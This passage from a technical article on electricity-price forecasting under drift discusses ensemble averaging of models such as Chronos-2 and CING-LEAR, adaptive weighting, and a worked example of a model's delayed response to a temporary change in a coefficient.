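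The identity that Song and Ding use for repeated runs also holds for different models. The squared error of an equal-weight average therefore can't exceed the mean of the models' squared errors, and it falls further below that mean the more the models disagree. In *DeepBooTS*, Liang, Chen and colleagues use a weighted version of the identity and conclude that ensembles reduce the damage from drift by lowering variance without adding bias. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, such as the same outdated response to gas prices.

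The two models don't have to differ in their covariates. Pan and Ezzat averaged the forecasts of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR, a method designed for electricity prices, and both models used covariates.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.105 | 5.719 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.202 | 5.843 |
| Average | 3.922 | 5.470 |

The average had a mean absolute error 4.5% below that of Chronos-2 and was the best model both during price spikes and outside them. Putting the root mean squared errors into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.79 between the two models' errors. Pan and Ezzat chose the pair for their scores in the same test, so the result probably slightly overstates how well the average would do on new data. If the gas price caused errors in both models at once, their errors would become more alike and averaging would reduce them less.

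The weights can also change over time. El Mahtout and Ziel combined ten versions of their model and gave more weight to those that had been more accurate up to the previous day. This lowered the mean absolute error by 4% before the crisis, 2% during it and 6% afterwards. The gain may have been smallest in the crisis because all ten versions used the same covariates. Adding a version without covariates would allow weight to shift to it, though only after the other versions had begun to fail.

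### The wait before a change appears in the data

None of these methods can respond to a change before it appears in the data. In the worked example, the old model's excess error is 0.36 on the first day after the drop, whether the operator last retrained it the day before or a year earlier. A fixed average limits the excess error from the first day because the operator chose it in advance, but for the same reason it loses some accuracy while the relationship holds.

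A brief disturbance can raise a model's error both while it lasts and after it ends. Suppose the true coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.2 for 30 days and then returns to 0.8. A model that starts at 0.8 and closes 5% of the gap to the true value each day will have lowered its coefficient to 0.33 by the end. Its excess error is then 0.22 just as conditions return to normal, while a model that had stayed at 0.8 would have none.

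Sometimes the operator knows about a change before it appears in the data. If a pipeline is due to close on 1 March, the operator can reduce the weight on the gas price that morning, using records of any earlier closure.
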